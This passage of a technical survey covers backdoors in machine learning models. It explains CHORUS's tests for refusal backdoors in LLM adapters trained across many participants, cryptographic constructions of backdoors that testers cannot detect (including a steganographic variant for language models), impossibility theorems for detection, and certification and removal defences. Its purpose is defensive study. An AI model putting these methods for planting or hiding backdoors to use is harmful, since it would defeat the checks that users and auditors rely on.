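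Biswas and colleagues put a long trigger in 30% of an adapter's training examples and trained it until the backdoor worked every time. The trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of the model's output, so Microsoft's scanner would have had no trigger text to analyse.

CHORUS uses two other tests. The first builds on ICLScan's dummy backdoor. The receiver shows the model a few sample requests with answers. One of the requests contains an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", and its answer is a refusal. The receiver then makes a new request with the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor is more likely to copy the refusal than a clean model, even though the word isn't the attacker's trigger. Each receiver tries 30 such prompts and treats a refusal rate above 25% as suspicious. The receivers of the same adapter share their results and decide by majority.

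The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The receivers collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely it becomes to write a phrase $y$ after seeing it in the prompt:

$$\Delta(y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid \text{shown}) - \ell(y \mid \text{not shown})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability per token. An adapter that has memorised the phrase was already likely to write it, so the example changes $\ell$ little. The receiver measures its own adapter the same way and divides the sender's result by its own. A ratio below 0.1 leads to rejection. In one case, an attacker's refusal phrase gave −0.08 on the attacker's adapter and 1.07 on the receiver's, a ratio of −0.07. The receiver ignores stock phrases such as "Here is a", because the example barely changes $\ell$ for them on its own adapter either.

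Across runs with one to three attackers, the attackers' ratios were at most 0.024, while honest contributors' ratios were at least 0.110. The threshold of 0.1 is close to the lowest honest ratio, so other models or data might need a different threshold.

In the main tests, one of 16 participants was malicious, each participant had three neighbours, and the data were heterogeneous. The tests used two models and two sets of instructions, and compared CHORUS with a version of AlignIns that each participant ran on the adapters it received. Attack success is the average across the attacker's neighbours.

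| Model and data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AlignIns | Attack success, CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected, CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

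CHORUS caught every malicious adapter in these tests, and AlignIns caught 75.0–96.8%. AlignIns also rejected many honest adapters, mainly because its standard threshold excludes at least one contributor in almost every round. Having few adapters to compare also made attackers harder to spot. The researchers reran part of the AlignIns analysis on saved adapters from later rounds. It flagged the attacker's adapter for only one of the attacker's three neighbours when it compared adapters within each neighbour's own neighbourhood, but for all three when it compared adapters across the whole network.

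With Llama on the Alpaca data, CHORUS's first test alone caught 90.3% of malicious adapters, and its second alone caught 91.8%. The first works from the start but weakens as the attacker's adapter memorises its refusal, because an example in the prompt then has less effect. The second needs a few rounds to collect phrases, but memorisation makes it more reliable.

The second test also helped against an attacker who knew the first test and trained to pass it. The attacker's adapter passed the first test by round 15, but the second test still rejected it. This result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not try an attacker who trained against both tests.

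The vote requires most of every participant's neighbours to be honest. In runs with up to three attackers, the researchers placed them so that no honest participant had more than one malicious neighbour, and CHORUS again caught every attack. Real attackers may be less evenly spread. If three attackers were placed at random among 16 participants with three neighbours each, about one honest participant on average would have two malicious neighbours. Those two could outvote the third neighbour and make the participant reject an honest adapter.

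Training with CHORUS took 3.0–4.1 times as long as training without it. Both tests were set up to find refusals, so detecting a backdoor that made the model write insecure code, for example, would require at least a different first test. Whoever designs that test has to guess what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

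## What cannot be detected: signature backdoors and the no-free-lunch theorem

An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using a trigger made from a digital signature that only the attacker can produce. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no single detector can handle every kind of data and every backdoor unless there are very few possible inputs. Both results concern the worst case, so a detector may still catch weaker attackers. Some defences also limit or remove a backdoor without having to find it.

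### A trigger that nobody can forge

A digital signature shows who wrote a message. The writer signs with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message would take an infeasible amount of computation, even for someone who has seen many valid signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary model. The check treats some details of each application as a message and others as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. The company can then sell customers a service that tells them which small details to change.

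The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a tester could efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The two disagree only on inputs with a valid signature, so the tester could also forge signatures efficiently. The proof requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

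Random testing cannot realistically find such a trigger. If one random input in $2^{128}$ contained a valid signature, a tester would need about $10^{39}$ clean tests to rule out the trigger, by the earlier bound of $3/n$. At a billion tests a second, this would take about $3 \times 10^{22}$ years. Trigger inversion would also fail, because each message needs its own signature, so there is no single pattern to find. For the same reason, someone who captures a few triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones.

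### When the tester can read the weights

The signature backdoor is black-box undetectable, which means that no efficient tester can recognise it by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. A tester cannot recognise a white-box undetectable backdoor even with the weights, architecture and training data.

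Formally, let $A$ be any efficient testing program that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored model})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{clean model})=1]\big|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power as the size $n$ of the problem grows. A program that flags 5% of clean models would also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

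Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for some simple models. The main one uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes:

$$h(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training sets only the weights $w_i$. An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern in one secret direction. With this pattern, adding a secret key to the input shifts every $g_i \cdot x$ by a whole number plus almost exactly a half, which reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, terms of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4 become −0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, so their sum changes from 1.1 to −1.1 and the model gives the opposite answer.

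The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Cryptographers believe they are hard even for quantum computers. A similar backdoor for a small network with one hidden layer depends on sparse PCA being hard, which is the problem of finding a weak signal that affects only a few coordinates.

In the random-features attack, the attacker runs the training honestly and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who checked every training step would still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the customer could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

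This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature backdoor lacks. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Developers also train every layer of most neural networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive that.

An attacker can provably rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but is never changed by further training with gradient descent, the standard method. Fine-tuning would then leave a signature backdoor intact. But in continual learning, the owner would soon notice that the model could not learn a new task.

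### Obfuscated models and a working implementation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data. The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs behave identically, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

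| Construction | Tester's access | Models | Assumptions | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Questions and answers | Any | One-way functions | No |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Everything | A model with a random, untrained first layer | Hard lattice problems | Yes |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Everything | Any network that the developer obfuscates | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | No |

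Kalavasis and colleagues also designed a version for language models that uses steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Their theorem compares obfuscated backdoored models with obfuscated clean ones, so a customer could avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the random-features backdoor using only two standard Python numerical libraries, so an attacker would not need special cryptographic software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). They tested the models' weights and answers and found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models. But other tests might find a difference, and Collins and colleagues did not reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems. Most of their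 tests also used an approximate method of drawing the random numbers, which the original proof may not cover.

### One detector for every backdoor

The cryptographic results assume a tester with limited computing power. Pichler and colleagues' theorem applies even with unlimited computing power, because the limit on detection comes from how much the data can reveal.

The theorem assumes that the detector has the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data are distributed, but does not know what poisoned examples look like. In practice, a detector would have less information, only a trained model and some clean examples. If detection is impossible under the theorem's assumptions, it is also impossible with less information.

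Pichler and colleagues call a detector universal if it works without knowing the attacker's strategy. It has to keep its error at or below $\alpha$ for every allowed combination of clean data and backdoor. The error is the average of the rate of missed backdoors and the rate of false alarms, so guessing gives 0.5. A second number, $\beta$, limits how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap, with 0 meaning no overlap. If there are $|X|$ possible inputs, counting their labels as part of them, the number of training examples $N$ must satisfy

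$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

For an error of 0.1, an overlap of 0.01 and a million possible inputs, this gives

$$N \ge -0.80+\sqrt{0.65+9{,}999\times 1.61}\approx 126$$

There are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, which raises the bound to about $10^{117}$ examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Pichler and colleagues calculate that at least $10^{3697}$ examples are needed with an overlap of 0.001. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, every detector has some combination of data and backdoor on which it does no better than guessing.

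The proof uses a case in which every possible input is equally common in clean data. The attacker picks 1% of the inputs at random and draws all the poisoned examples from those. With a million possible inputs, the attacker uses 10,000, all of which also occur in clean data. No single example is suspicious, so the only clue is that some inputs recur too often. As with shared birthdays in a group, repeats become likely only once the number of draws is around the square root of the number of possibilities, which is 100 for the attacker's 10,000 inputs.

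This case is very unrealistic for images, because if all black-and-white images are equally common, nearly all the clean data look like television static. A detector that assumes the clean images are photographs is not universal in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to it. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific settings. They conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attacker, and that many published methods rely on unstated ones.

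The road-sign backdoor is much easier to detect. Correctly labelled data contain almost no stop signs labelled "speed limit", so the overlap is close to zero, and at exactly zero the bound disappears. But this helps only a defender who can see the training data and knows what clean data look like.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that universal detection is possible when there are few enough possible inputs. However, with 100 possible inputs, 10% of the examples poisoned, and the same error and overlap as before, their guarantee requires about 3.9 million examples.

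They also make the practical criticism that developers test almost all defences only on backdoored models and report no false-positive rate on clean ones. A detector that flagged every model would score perfectly in such a test. The tests of *BadBone* and *Dormant Backdoor* had this gap.

### When a defender can win

Even a defender who knows exactly what the clean model should do may be unable to check a suspect model in reasonable time. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a neural network computes the same function as a given clean one is NP-hard in general. A network can encode a logical puzzle so that it misbehaves only on an input that solves the puzzle. To rule out misbehaviour, the defender has to show that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for every puzzle. Many puzzles are easy, so this doesn't mean that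 every backdoor is hard to find.

The task may be easier if the defender only has to judge one input at a time, while the model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean model $f$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
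3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The random choice of trigger matters because, if the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the backdoored model from the original.

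With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the set of models the attacker may choose from. This is the largest number of inputs that those models can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible they are. If it is $d$, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

$$1-\text{constant}\times d\,\varepsilon$$

and never below one half. The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

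The defender collects the suspect model's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. A backdoor changes so few answers that a small sample will probably miss them all. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and $d$ is 100. The proof then uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, each with at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer. With enough votes, the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

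Neural networks are much more flexible. If the image model with 2.7 million parameters had a VC dimension of 2.7 million, the same calculation would guarantee 95% success only for backdoors that affect at most about one input in 800 million. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for large problems.

Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the models from examples. They also show that no efficient defence exists for logical circuits in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker obfuscates both the original circuit and the altered one, so the defender cannot recognise the altered circuit even when given the triggered input.

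The structure of some models makes defence faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. If all inputs are equally common, a branch that ends after 20 tests handles about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long branch in either the clean or the altered tree, while ordinary inputs rarely reach one. The defender can therefore count the tests and reject the input if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues have not found a comparable shortcut for neural networks.

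### What a federated participant controls

The undetectable backdoors need much more control than a federated participant normally has. The signature attack adds a component to the model, while a participant can only propose changes to existing parameters. The server then averages those changes with everyone else's. A participant who replaced the whole shared model might be able to install a signature check in the existing parameters, but a limit on update size would make this difficult, and later honest training could damage the check. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs do not show that a participant could overcome these obstacles.

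The random-features attack requires control of the random starting weights, which the server usually chooses. The obfuscation attack happens after training, and an obfuscated model would probably be useless to participants who must train it further. These attacks are therefore a greater danger when the organiser is dishonest or when a project starts from a model supplied by someone else. An auditor who repeats training steps from a saved model, as Seddik and colleagues propose, would not notice a backdoor already in that model.

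Pichler and colleagues' theorem also does not fit federated learning exactly. They treat the training set as a single pool in which every example is equally likely to be poisoned. A federated server may know which updates came from the same participant and can compare them over many rounds. This could help detection, although the server lacks the raw data that the theorem assumes the detector has.

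None of these results rules out catching attackers with limited skill or control. FedMAST, for example, rejected every malicious update when its developers tested it against the distributed attack. But no number of such tests can prove that a detector will work against every attacker.

### A certificate instead of a detector

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) limits the effect of poisoned data on the model's answers without trying to identify attackers. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual, scales down the whole shared model if its norm exceeds a bound $\rho$, and then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, and each input gets the label that most copies choose. The server needs only the combined update for this, so the basic method should work with secure aggregation.

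Each answer comes with a certified radius. If the trigger pattern that the attackers added to their training data has a norm below this radius, the answer is the same as it would have been with clean training data. When $R$ attackers all behave alike, the radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{R\,a\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2C}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up. Each attacker has strength $a$, which grows with the attacker's weight in the average, the share of poisoned data and any enlargement of the update. $L$ measures how strongly a change in the data can affect training. $C$ is at most 1 and shrinks during honest rounds after the attack.

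Doubling the number of attackers halves the radius. A clearer vote increases it. For example, if the shares change from 70% and 10% to 90% and 5%, the radius grows by about 54%. More noise also increases the radius, but too much makes the copies disagree and the answers less accurate.

In theory, enough honest rounds would make the radius arbitrarily large, but this has little practical use. If $\rho$ is twice $\sigma$, 100 honest rounds increase the radius about tenfold. But even a simple classifier for 28 by 28 pixel digits has 7,850 parameters, and noise at that level would have a norm about 44 times the largest allowed for the model. When $\rho$ is much larger than $\sigma$, extra rounds have almost no effect on the radius.

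The guarantee also has narrow conditions:

- The loss must be convex, which it generally isn't for neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, on digits and loan data.
- All the attackers strike once, in the same round. Xie and colleagues suggest applying the analysis repeatedly to cover repeated attacks, but CRFL eventually failed in the 12,000-round test described earlier, where the attackers never stopped.
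- The server has to assume a number and strength of attackers to calculate the radius.
- The certificate covers small changes to the data. Xie and colleagues suggest treating a rare-input trigger as a change to the whole image, but so large a change could easily exceed the radius.

A certified answer can also be wrong, because the guarantee is only that the poison did not change it.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), CRFL stopped a stronger attack only with enough noise to cause "a huge sacrifice on accuracy". A later method might lose less accuracy. In one comparison in *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), it was 73.4% accurate, compared with 70.2% for CRFL, and had a larger certified radius. Some of the radii in that comparison are negative,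 so they cannot be plain distances and are hard to interpret.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to get the right answer from a model that may still have a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. A simple signature trigger would usually stop working, because the noise would make the signature invalid.

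They prove that inputs much closer together than the noise level get nearly the same averaged answer, whatever the attacker did to the model. The averaging takes a constant number of queries, and its answers are nearly as accurate as the original model's if the correct answer changes smoothly from one input to the next. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that survives it. The method would also do little to correct a backdoored model that misreads Southwest aeroplanes, since a slightly noisy picture of a Southwest plane still shows a Southwest plane.

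Christiano and colleagues describe 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan on removing backdoors without detecting them. The defender queries the suspect model and uses its outputs either to compute an accurate output for one input or to build an entire clean model. The proofs cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial and, for building a clean model, functions made up largely of a few strong wave-like components.

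Suppose, for example, that a model should multiply its input by 3 but has a backdoor at 7. To find the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, say 20, and queries the model at 27 and 20. The model returns 81 and 60, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. If the random number comes from a wide enough range and the backdoor affects 1% of inputs, each query has about a 1% chance of hitting it, so the result is correct at least about 98% of the time. The attacker's choice of trigger no longer matters, because the defender submits random inputs in place of the triggered one. But the method depends on a known relationship between the answers to different inputs, and a network that classifies photographs has no such simple rule.
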